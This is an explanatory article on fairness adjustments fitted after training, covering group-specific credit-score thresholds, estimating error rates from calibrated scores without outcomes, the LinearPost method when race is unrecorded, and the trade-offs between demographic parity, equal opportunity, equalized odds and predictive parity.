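# Fairness adjustments fitted on unlabelled or borrowed data: when they work without the target population's outcomes and demographic records

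## Adjusting a credit score, and the data this takes

A fairness adjustment is a change to a trained model, or to the rule that turns its output into decisions, that aims to make the model treat demographic groups alike by some stated measure. Banks, courts and hospitals use models trained on records of past cases, and these models often make more mistakes about one group than another. A lending model may turn down a larger share of the Black applicants who would have repaid than of the white applicants who would have repaid. Since 2016, researchers have published hundreds of papers on correcting such differences, often without rebuilding the model.

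In the standard research setting, whoever makes the adjustment has a sample of the people the model will judge, including each person's group and true outcome. Outside research, such data is often unavailable. A lender learns whether people repay only after lending to them, and US law mostly forbids it to ask their race. A hospital that buys a model may treat quite different patients from those the vendor studied. Good results in the standard setting therefore don't establish how well an adjustment works with incomplete data or data about other people.

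### A score, a cutoff and two populations

The standard example is a credit score, a number that a formula computes from a person's borrowing record. A higher score means a lower expected risk of default, and a lender usually approves people who score above a cutoff. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to change only the cutoffs so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their race.

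In this example, the credit score is the base model, meaning the trained model before any adjustment. The outcome label is the recorded true answer for a person, here whether they repaid. The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, here race. The tuning data are the records used to fit the adjustment, and they can be unrelated to the records used to train the base model. For example, a credit bureau can build its score on millions of private files, and an outsider can later fit new cutoffs on a separate sample.

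The source population is the people the available data describe, and the target population is the people the adjusted model will score. The two can easily differ. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that repayment records exist only for applicants whom a lender approved, while the new rule applies to every applicant. They consider a policy fair only if it is fair on the population to which the lender applies it.

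### Four criteria, and one set of numbers

"Alike" can mean several things. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable decision (the lender grants the loan), Y = 1 for a positive outcome (the applicant would repay it), and A for the applicant's group, a or b.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the people in each group whose true outcome is positive. That rate is the true positive rate:

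P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people whose outcome is negative, so that false positive rates (here, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan) must match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It requires that a favourable decision be right equally often in every group:

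P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Now suppose that 100 people apply from each group. In group a, 50 would repay; in group b, 30 would. The lender accepts 40 from each. If all 40 accepted applicants in group a are repayers, and the 40 accepted in group b include all 30 repayers there, the rates come out like this:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
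| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0/50 = 0.00 | 10/70 = 0.14 |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 40/40 = 1.00 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

Demographic parity holds and the other three criteria fail. The lender refuses one in five repayers in group a and none in group b. Nobody can tell this without the outcomes, because the same 40 acceptances in each group would also fit a lender whose acceptances included 25 repayers in group a and 15 in group b. The true positive rate would then be 0.5 in both groups, and equal opportunity would hold. Even an inspector who knew that the groups contained 50 and 30 repayers could conclude only that the true positive rate is between 0 and 0.8 in group a and between 0 and 1 in group b.

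The criteria also conflict. A lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly 50 people from group a and 30 from group b, which satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for this reason, and because it lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for selection in equal proportion, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

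Chouldechova's own subject was a quarrel over COMPAS, a commercial score that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, which is predictive parity (applied here to an unfavourable decision). Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. In the terms of the loan example, the rates within any group obey

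FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the share of repayers in the group and PPV is the share of accepted applicants who repay. For group b this gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.25/0.75 × 1 = 0.14, as it should. If two groups share the same PPV and have different values of p, their error rates cannot both match, barring a rule that never accepts a defaulter. In the COMPAS data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable once predictive parity held. The choice of criterion is therefore a substantive one, and no amount of tuning data settles it.

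### Three meanings of "unlabelled"

Which criteria anyone can check depends on what the records hold, and here the word "unlabelled" causes trouble, because it can cover three situations.

The records may include the protected attribute but lack outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume target data of this kind, which contain only each person's features and group. Such records are enough to check demographic parity, which compares only decisions across groups. Checking the three other criteria requires outcomes from elsewhere or an added assumption.

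Records may instead include outcomes but lack the protected attribute, as is usual for American lenders. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), federal law generally prohibits lenders from collecting race and similar data on non-mortgage credit applications, and credit bureau files contain no personal demographic information except dates of birth. More recently, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform, notes that underwriting algorithms leave out race and gender to comply with fair lending law. Such a lender can calculate how often its approved loans default overall, but it can't calculate any of the four fairness criteria for race.

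Finally, both outcomes and demographic records may be missing, as with a stack of new applications. A lender can use these to compare the distribution of scores in the target population with that in the source population, but can't learn anything about groups from them.

In machine learning, "unlabelled" normally means only that outcomes are missing. Unlabelled data may or may not include race or sex, so a method that achieves fairness "with unlabelled data" may still need demographic records that many institutions do not have.

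### Where one can intervene

A developer can adjust a credit score for fairness at three points. Before training, they can reweight or resample the records to weaken the link between group and outcome. During training, they can add a penalty for unequal treatment to the model's objective. *findr* (2026), a credit-risk method, does this by penalising the distance between the groups' score distributions. After training, they can remap the model's outputs without changing the model.

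Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, observe that cleaning the data does not in general guarantee a fair model, and that building the constraint into training requires specialised optimisation. Both approaches also require access to the training pipeline. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that organisations usually lack this access because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule, or because an online service returns predictions without showing how the model was built. These organisations can intervene only after the model is finished. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) covers six adjustments for one such case, an early-warning system controlled by a vendor. None of them needs the model's parameters or training procedure, but one needs the institution's own feature data to build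 a stand-in for the model.

### The 2016 method, step by step

The method of Hardt and colleagues belongs to this last type. It starts from tuning data with three columns: score, group, outcome.

The first step is to split the records into four sets by group (a or b) and outcome (repaid or defaulted). For any cutoff t, a group's true positive rate is the share of its repayers who score above t, and its false positive rate is the share of its defaulters who do. As t moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, the pair (false positive rate, true positive rate) traces the group's ROC curve from (0, 0), where nobody gets a loan, to (1, 1), where everybody does. A high curve means that the score separates repayers from defaulters well in that group, and a diagonal line means that it does no better than chance.

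Equal opportunity can be met with one fixed threshold per group, the score above which members of that group receive the favourable decision. To set the thresholds, the lender picks a true positive rate, say 0.8, and finds the cutoff on each group's curve that reaches it. The lender then repeats this for other rates, works out the expected loss at each, and keeps the rate with the lowest loss.

Equalized odds is harder because the groups must have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, and their ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. The lender can solve this by randomising between two thresholds. Suppose that in group b a cutoff of 640 gives a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8. In group a, where the score works better, a cutoff of 700 gives (0.1, 0.7) and a cutoff of 600 gives (0.3, 0.9), but no single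 cutoff gives (0.2, 0.8). So the lender accepts everyone in group a above 700, rejects everyone below 600, and tosses a fair coin for those in between. The expected rates for group a are then (0.2, 0.8), which match group b's, so equalized odds holds.

If group a's ROC curve in the example bulges above the straight line between those two points, as ROC curves normally do, some single cutoff would have accepted more repayers at the same false positive rate. The lender deliberately gives up those extra repayers, and two applicants from the same group with the same score may get different decisions. In general, the lender can choose only points that lie on or under every group's curve, so the group for which the score works worst limits the choice for all groups. Hardt and colleagues consider this a merit because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender,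 who can pay for better data.

The procedure needs only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, which a table of counts can supply. It doesn't use the applicants' features, so the base model's formula and training data can stay confidential. But fitting the thresholds requires the protected attribute, and the lender must also know each new applicant's group to apply the right threshold. Xian and Zhao call this the attribute-aware setting. In their attribute-blind alternative, a second model estimates each person's group from the features.

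In American lending, the second use is more legally awkward. A cutoff that depends on race looks very much like unlawful "disparate treatment", which the Federal Reserve describes as treating similarly situated applicants differently on a prohibited basis such as race. The 2016 credit study is best read as measuring what each criterion would cost.

### What the credit data showed

The study's data came from the Federal Reserve's report, which Congress ordered in 2003. Federal Reserve staff obtained the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 people from the credit bureau TransUnion, and an update for December 2004 to see who had fallen behind on payments. The report was the first work to link a large, nationally representative sample of credit records to personal demographic records.

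To make that link, the Federal Reserve matched almost 80% of the sample to Social Security files, where applicants for a card can state their race. Before 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". For people who had applied only before that year, staff used a statistical model to predict who would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American if the form had offered those options. Part of the race data is therefore an inferred attribute, meaning a protected attribute estimated from other data. All the curves leave out the about 20% of the sample who had no credit score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Black people and young people were less likely than others to have a score.

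Hardt and colleagues counted a person as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. They noted that lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, and that 82% of people with this score did not default. They therefore assumed that a lender loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much by lending to a defaulter as by turning away a repayer, and computed the most profitable rule under each constraint for four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white.

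| Rule | How it sets the cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's cutoff where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal acceptance among non-defaulters and among defaulters, with randomising | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal acceptance overall | 69.8% |

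A single cutoff reduced the lender's profit very little, but among people who would not default, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed it by design, and reduced profit by less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. Equalized odds reduced profit more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because under it the lender cannot profit from the score's greater accuracy for white applicants.

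These figures are old and come from a simulated lender. The outcome was default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan (about 2% at the same cutoff). More importantly, Hardt and colleagues ignored sampling error and treated the distribution as known, so they fitted the thresholds and calculated the profit on the same population. The criteria hold exactly because the source and target populations are identical.

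The 2016 comparison left out predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) adds it, using later summary statistics on the same kind of score for Black and white people only. The paper starts from a calibrated score, which matches observed frequencies, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the positive outcome. The most accurate rule still violated predictive parity, because 91% of favourable decisions were correct for white applicants and 79% for Black applicants. Making both favourable and unfavourable decisions equally reliable across the two groups lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%, and no simple threshold could do this for the white group.

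More recent American credit records also show the criteria disagreeing. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. By calibration, the score is therefore too high for Black borrowers. Yet according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, which reports on the same research, Black 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records both before and after being scored have scores on average more than 30 points below those of their white counterparts. By equal opportunity, the score is therefore too low for Black borrowers. A lender acting on the first finding would raise the cutoff for Black applicants, and one acting on the second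 would lower it.

### How far the method carries

Because group thresholds are so simple, many researchers suspected that more sophisticated methods would beat them. Hardt and colleagues had partly answered this by proving a limit on the possible improvement. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the adjusted rule's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible equalized-odds rule by at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the largest difference between the actual score and the best possible score in the share of people above a cutoff, taken over all groups, outcomes and cutoffs. A nearly ideal score therefore gives a nearly ideal adjusted rule. The bound is weak for poor scores, and other researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting a restricted model after training does worse than constraining it during training.

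*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared fairness methods that act on the training data or during training with a simpler method, which takes the single most accurate model and sets a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt trained and evaluated 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US census's American Community Survey. To compare the methods on equal terms, they first undid each method's fairness constraint by refitting its thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good the underlying scores were. The simpler method was at least as accurate as every other method at every level of unfairness. The result is strong for tables of survey data, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

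Cruz and Hardt's result is also based on very favourable data. They fitted the thresholds on a random fifth of each dataset, with everyone's race and outcome recorded, and tested them on another random fifth, so the tuning and test data came from the same population by design.

Even thresholds fitted on good data eventually have to be refitted. *findr* notes that lenders move their cutoffs as their capital, appetite for risk and regulations change, and that thresholds that satisfy a fairness criterion at one cutoff may not satisfy it at another. Each move therefore requires a new fit, using tuning data that still describe the applicants.

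Populations can also change between source and target, and two kinds of change matter most. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes, but the chance of the outcome for a person with given features does not. Kallus and Zhou simulate this with a lender who approved past applicants based on their numbers of bank accounts and missed payments. Approved borrowers therefore differ from the full pool of applicants on both measures, but people in the same group with the same record are equally likely to repay whether or not they were approved. In prevalence shift, the share of positive outcomes changes, but the mix of features among people with a given outcome does not. A recession that increases defaults would be an example if the credit records of defaulters and of repayers stayed much the same.

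The 2016 method needs the score, group and outcome of people like those the lender will judge. A lender without outcomes might use the score's predicted probabilities instead. One without race records might guess race from surname and address, and one with no data on its own applicants might borrow thresholds fitted elsewhere. The calculation produces thresholds with any of these substitutes, but the fairness criterion may not hold among the people who apply.

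## Unlabelled data: using predicted probabilities in place of outcomes

Suppose a lender trains a score on past applicants whose outcomes it knows, then applies it to new applicants from the same population. It knows the new applicants' race but not yet whether they will repay. If the score is calibrated, the lender can estimate each group's true positive rate from the score alone.

### Counting repayers without knowing who they are

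Among a hundred people with a calibrated score of 0.4, about forty will repay. The lender can't tell which forty, but it doesn't need to know that to estimate a rate. Adding up the scores of everyone in a group gives the expected number of repayers in the group, and adding up the scores of only the people it accepts gives the expected number of repayers among them. Dividing the second sum by the first gives an estimate of the group's true positive rate.

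Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, built a fairness adjustment on this fact. Write η for the chance that a person with given features and group has a positive outcome, and g for the decision (1 to accept, 0 to reject). For group s,

P(g = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) = E[η × g | S = s] / E[η | S = s]

where E[… | S = s] is the average over the group. The left side is the true positive rate, which equals the share of the group that is both accepted and creditworthy, divided by the share that is creditworthy. The decision depends only on features and group, so one person's chance of being both is η × g. Once the lender has learned η, the right side requires no outcomes.

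Consider an example with ten applicants and a threshold of 0.5. Each applicant represents thousands of people with the same score, so random variation averages out.

| | Scores | Sum of scores | Sum among accepted | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.767 |
| Group b | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.583 |

The lender can close the gap by accepting each person in group b who has a score of 0.4 with probability 0.55. The accepted sum in group b is then 1.4 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 1.84, and 1.84/2.4 = 0.767.

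The scores can be used to estimate the other criteria in the same way. Replacing each score by one minus the score gives the false positive rates, here 0.35 for group a and 0.23 for group b before the adjustment. The average score among accepted people estimates how often a favourable decision is right, which predictive parity compares across groups.

The lender needs to keep the probabilities and not round them to guesses. If it treated everyone above 0.5 as a repayer and everyone below as a defaulter, the estimated true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, and the estimated gap would be zero. Rounded guesses, called pseudo-labels, are still common for training a model further. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) applies them to software that classifies faces as male or female, and keeps only guesses above a confidence cutoff. Its comparison runs with true labels show how much the choice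 of data matters. Training on one public face collection cut the accuracy gap between the sexes from 49 points to 26, and the gap fell below 1 point only after further training that included labelled faces from the same collection as the test faces.

### When the scores are wrong

Suppose the two people in group b with a score of 0.4 really have a 0.2 chance of repaying. Group b then contains 2.0 expected repayers instead of 2.4, and the adjusted rule accepts 1.4 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 1.62 of them. Group b's real true positive rate is therefore 0.81, against 0.767 in group a. Accepting those two people with probability one third instead of 0.55 would have equalised the rates.

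If their real chance is 0.1, the adjustment increases the gap from 0.01 to 0.07. The lender can't detect either mistake from the new applications, because they contain no outcomes.

Checking calibration over all past borrowers may not reveal the problem. If people with a score of 0.4 are split evenly between the groups, and 60% of them repay in group a but 20% in group b, then 40% repay overall. The score looks calibrated, but it is too low for group a and too high for group b. The estimate requires a score that is calibrated within each group, and the lender can establish that only with past outcomes and demographic records.

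### Choosing the thresholds

Chzhen and colleagues proved that the most accurate rule satisfying equal opportunity uses one threshold per group, and that a single number θ sets both. Let p_a be the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay, and p_b the same for group b. Then

threshold for group a = 1 / (2 − θ/p_a)

threshold for group b = 1 / (2 + θ/p_b)

At θ = 0 both thresholds are 0.5, the most accurate choice when fairness plays no role. Raising θ makes the rule stricter for group a and more lenient for group b.

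The lender first trains the score on records with features, group and outcome, then takes a fresh set of records with features and group only. It estimates p_a and p_b by multiplying each group's average score by its share of the fresh records. It then tries values of θ between −2 and 2, estimates the gap in true positive rates for each, and keeps the value with the smallest gap.

For the ten applicants, p_a is 0.30 and p_b is 0.24, and the gap is smallest when θ lies between 0.10 and 0.12. Group a's threshold is then just above 0.6 and group b's just above 0.4. This rule rejects the person in group a with a score of 0.6 and accepts nobody new in group b, which gives estimated rates of 0.567 and 0.583. It reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, compared with 0.22 for admitting people from group b at random, as above. Equalising opportunity with the smallest loss of correct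 decisions can therefore leave every decision about the worse-off group unchanged. Better data would not settle whether that counts as a success, because the question is about the criterion.

Chzhen and colleagues also proved that the gap shrinks to zero and the accuracy approaches the best possible as both samples grow. This requires the learned score to converge to the true chances, which they consider the most demanding of their assumptions. They tested the method on five small public datasets. These are the results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees:

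| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (heart patients) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| German (loan applicants) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Drug (drug use) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The 2016 group-threshold method, which uses outcomes, left gaps of 0.05 to 0.09 on the same forests, larger than those left by the method without outcomes. A likely reason is that outcomes, each a 0 or a 1, are noisy in small samples, while the score is smoother and draws on the whole training set.

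The table is weaker evidence for tuning without outcomes than it looks. Because the datasets were so small, Chzhen and colleagues used the same records to train the score and to tune the thresholds, so the score had already learned from the outcomes of the people used for tuning. In a separate test, they kept outcomes for only a tenth of the data and added increasing numbers of records without outcomes. On the Adult dataset, the gap fell from 0.06 with no added records to 0.04 when eight tenths of the data were added without outcomes, but this drop was about as large as the variation between runs.

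Two of the datasets are also poor choices. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS, citing measurement bias and leakage of the outcome into the features. They also excluded the German credit data, which has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and is encoded in a way that makes people's sex impossible to recover.

### Why demographic parity needs no outcomes

A lender that records its applicants' race can check demographic parity by counting acceptances, so errors in its scores can make its decisions less accurate without affecting parity. In the example, it accepts three of five people in group a and two of five in group b. It can raise the expected count in group b to three by accepting each person there who scores 0.4 half of the time. If those people's real chance of repaying is 0.2, the lender makes more bad loans than the scores predict, but the expected acceptance rates are still equal.

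Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) proved in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* that their adjustment nearly satisfies demographic parity however bad the base model is, given enough unlabelled records that include the protected attribute and were not used to train the model. Because these records don't need outcomes, it is also realistic to collect as many from a small group as from a large one, which makes the estimate for the small group much steadier.

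Their classifier may also abstain and pass a case to a human, at a rate the user sets for each group. In their experiments, a moderate rate of abstention recovered the accuracy otherwise lost to demographic parity. The guarantee covers only the cases the classifier decides, and they warn that it assumes people will handle the rest accurately and fairly. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) applies the same two-sample design to classifiers that return a set of possible answers instead of one. The model is trained on a labelled sample, and the correction is fitted on a sample that records features and group membership.

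The reasoning also extends to models that predict a number, such as a student's grade average. Demographic parity then requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which estimates the distribution of predictions in each group, finds a common distribution that all groups can reach with the least total change, and moves each group's predictions onto it. Roughly, a student at the 30th percentile of their group gets the value at the 30th percentile of the common distribution. The paper's version adds random noise to the histograms of each group's predictions, so that the result reveals little about any one person. Coarser histograms made the predictions fairer but less accurate.

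### When the protected attribute is missing too

So far the lender has known each new applicant's group. Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, can work without that information. It uses two predictors trained beforehand on labelled data.

The risk estimate r(x, y) is the estimated chance that decision y is wrong for a person with features x. For a lender, the risk of accepting someone is one minus their score, and the risk of rejecting them is their score.

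The group predictor g(x, k) is the estimated probability that a person belongs to group k. For demographic parity, k is a group such as "Black". For equal opportunity, k must be a combination such as "Black and would repay", because the criterion concerns only people who would repay. Even a lender that records race must predict membership in these combined groups, because it doesn't yet know who will repay.

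For each person, LinearPost chooses the decision y that minimises

r(x, y) + Σ_k g(x, k) × w(y, k)

The added term counts for or against each possible decision, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. If all the weights w are zero, the rule makes the most accurate decision. For a yes-or-no decision under demographic parity, the rule gives each person their own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b, someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group a faces a threshold of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

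The weights come from a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, so that standard software can solve it exactly. Its unknowns are the probabilities π(x, y) of giving decision y to each person x in the tuning data. The program minimises the average risk, subject to two conditions. Each person's probabilities must add up to one. And for every group k and decision y that the criterion covers, the group's estimated rate of that decision,

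E[g(x, k) × π(x, y)] / E[g(x, k)]

must lie within α/2 of a common value, where α is the gap the user will tolerate. If k is "group b and would repay" and the lender knows who is in group b, g is simply the score for members of b and zero for everyone else. The ratio is then the same as in the example of the ten applicants.

Solving the program produces decisions for the people in the tuning data, who are not the people the lender wants to judge. It also shows, for each fairness constraint, how much the average risk would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. LinearPost converts these amounts into the weights, which the lender can then apply to anyone.

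| Step | Features | Protected attribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the risk estimate | yes | optional | yes |
| Train the group predictor | yes | yes | only for equal opportunity and equalized odds |
| Calibrate the group predictor (optional) | yes | yes | only for equal opportunity and equalized odds |
| Solve the linear program | yes | no | no |
| Decide a new case | yes | no | no |

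Solving the program takes only features, but somebody still has to supply the outcomes and demographic records that train the two predictors.

### Multicalibration and the price of each error

LinearPost treats its two predictors as exact, so its result depends on how wrong they are. Xian and Zhao separately bound how much each predictor's error can worsen the result.

If only the risk estimate is wrong, fairness is unaffected. The rule's average risk exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most the estimate's average absolute error, summed over the possible decisions.

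If the group predictor is wrong, fairness suffers, and the relevant error is its multicalibration error. A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of subgroups if it is calibrated inside every one of them as well as overall. The score that was right for 40% of people overall but wrong in both groups fails this test for the collection {a, b}. For LinearPost, the subgroups are the sets of people who share the same risk estimates and the same group predictions. The real gap between groups is then at most

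α + max_k Σ_C | E[(ĝ_k / E[ĝ_k] − g_k / E[g_k]) × 1(x in C)] |

where ĝ_k is the predicted chance of belonging to group k, g_k is the true chance, and the sum runs over those sets C. In words, the bound adds up the differences between each set's estimated share of a group and its true share.

In the example, the person in group b with a score of 0.8 accounts for 0.8/2.4 = 33% of the group's estimated repayers. If the two people with a score of 0.4 really have a 0.2 chance of repaying, that person accounts for 0.8/2.0 = 40% of the real ones. Adding up such differences over the five people gives 0.27. The adjustment's actual gap was 0.04, well within the bound. The bound guarantees a limit in the worst case but is a poor forecast of the actual gap.

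An inaccurate group predictor also reduces accuracy, and the loss grows when the user requires stricter fairness. If the predictor's error, measured by a stricter criterion than multicalibration, is 0.01, then a fairness tolerance of α = 0.1 gives a bound of 18 extra wrong decisions per hundred. At α = 0.01 the bound is 100 per hundred, so it gives no guarantee. Xian and Zhao constructed cases where the loss grows in the same way, up to a constant factor, so a better proof would not remove this dependence on the tolerance.

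The separation between the two errors applies best to demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the group predictor contains the outcome prediction, so a poor estimate of who will repay also reduces fairness, as it did in group b.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) reached a similar division for numerical predictions when the protected attribute is missing at decision time, in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. They restrict the predictions to a grid of values, which turns the requirement of the same distribution in every group into a finite list of constraints. They use labelled data to train one predictor for the outcome and one for the group, then tune the predictions on a stream of records that contain only features, processing each record without storing it. The unfairness is at most the optimisation error plus the group predictor's error,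 while the outcome predictor's error affects only accuracy. With exact predictors, the unfairness and the loss of accuracy both shrink with the square root of the number of unlabelled records, so halving them takes four times as many records.

They tested this on law students' grades and on violent crime rates in American communities, using 40% of the records as labelled data, 40% as unlabelled data and 20% for testing. The protected attribute was whether the student, or the majority of the community, was white. The method matched or beat an earlier one that builds the constraint into training. The earlier method's code ran for 13.5 hours.

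### LinearPost on incomes, defendants and biographies

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost without giving it the protected attribute at decision time. They used Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (5,278 defendants), a census income dataset (1,664,500 people), and 393,423 short biographies from which a language model predicted one of 28 occupations. The biographies were the most demanding case because equalized odds across two genders and 28 occupations produces 3,136 constraints. A rival method ran out of memory on equalized odds whenever there were more than two possible answers. LinearPost gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the post-training methods in most cases, with the clearest lead on these larger problems. Methods that act during training sometimes reached higher accuracy but mostly could not reduce the fairness gaps as much.

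One of the rival methods needs outcomes for tuning. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, compute a "bias score" for each person, which is high when the decision contributes a lot to the gap and the model is unsure about it. They reverse the decisions with high scores, and choose the cutoff on a validation set where they can measure the real gap. Measuring the real gap sometimes gave their method smaller gaps than LinearPost, but its search took much longer.

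Xian and Zhao let LinearPost also use the outcomes and demographic records in the tuning data, to calibrate its predictors and put the methods on an equal footing. The main comparisons therefore don't show how LinearPost performs with features alone. A further experiment without calibration comes closer to showing this. Calibrated predictors often led to smaller gaps, better accuracy or both, though not consistently across datasets, models and criteria. Very small tolerances also carried over badly from the tuning data to new people, which Xian and Zhao attribute to sampling error and errors in the group predictor.

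### Adjusting after training or during it

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) argue that adjusting a model after training can give very poor results, even if the model is the most accurate one possible.

In their example, a feature X, a group A and an outcome Y are each either 0 or 1. A agrees with Y 90% of the time and X agrees with Y 80% of the time, independently. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction copies A and ignores X. Because that prediction contains only the group, adjusting it to satisfy equalized odds means treating everybody alike, which makes it wrong half of the time. Copying X satisfies equalized odds without any adjustment and is wrong only 20% of the time. In general, if A is wrong with a small probability ε and X with probability 2ε, the best fair rule has an error of at most 2ε, while the adjusted rule has an error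 of at least 0.5.

The damage here comes from keeping only the model's yes-or-no answers. If the model had output probabilities, it would have given 0.97 to people with A = 1 and X = 1, 0.69 to those with A = 1 and X = 0, 0.31 to those with A = 0 and X = 1, and 0.03 to those with A = 0 and X = 0. A threshold of 0.8 for A = 1 and 0.2 for A = 0 would then accept exactly the people with X = 1, which is the fair rule.

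The other example in the paper can't be repaired this way. If the model may use only one feature, it picks A, and its probabilities carry no information about X. Adjusting the model yields a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25, while the best fair one-feature model has an error of at most 0.16. Real models always have some restriction of this kind, because nobody has unlimited data. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take fairness into account, with a correction afterwards. They also show that the exact version of this is computationally intractable, so they propose a looser criterion that one can train for.

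In a large empirical comparison, Cruz and Hardt found no trace of these counterexamples. They suggest that modern models for tabular data, such as gradient-boosted trees, already produce scores close to the best possible. They also note that earlier comparisons often held the threshold method to exact equality while allowing its rivals to meet the criterion approximately. But on three of their five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a method designed for fairness, with its constraint undone. Training with fairness in mind sometimes produces a better score, possibly because these methods use far more computing time. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds also relied on outcomes, so their result supports adjusting after training but doesn't show whether this works without outcomes.

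*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical condition under which adjustment works even with an imperfect score. The score must be multicalibrated with respect to the groups, the class of models one wants to compete with, and combinations of the two. The adjusted rule is then about as accurate as the best fair model in that class, and fitting it takes only a modest number of unlabelled records.

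The one-feature example fails this condition. Everyone with A = 1 gets a score of 0.9, but among them, 97% of people with X = 1 have a positive outcome, compared with 69% of people with X = 0. If the class of competing models includes a model that copies X, the score is not multicalibrated with respect to that class, and making it multicalibrated would require putting X back into the score.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also handle overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and by sex, with one parameter per group instead of one threshold for every combination. Learning a multicalibrated score takes about as much labelled data as solving one fair training problem directly, but the same score can then serve for many criteria and tolerances. They assume that the training data represent the population, and their experiments, on Pennsylvania census data, are preliminary.

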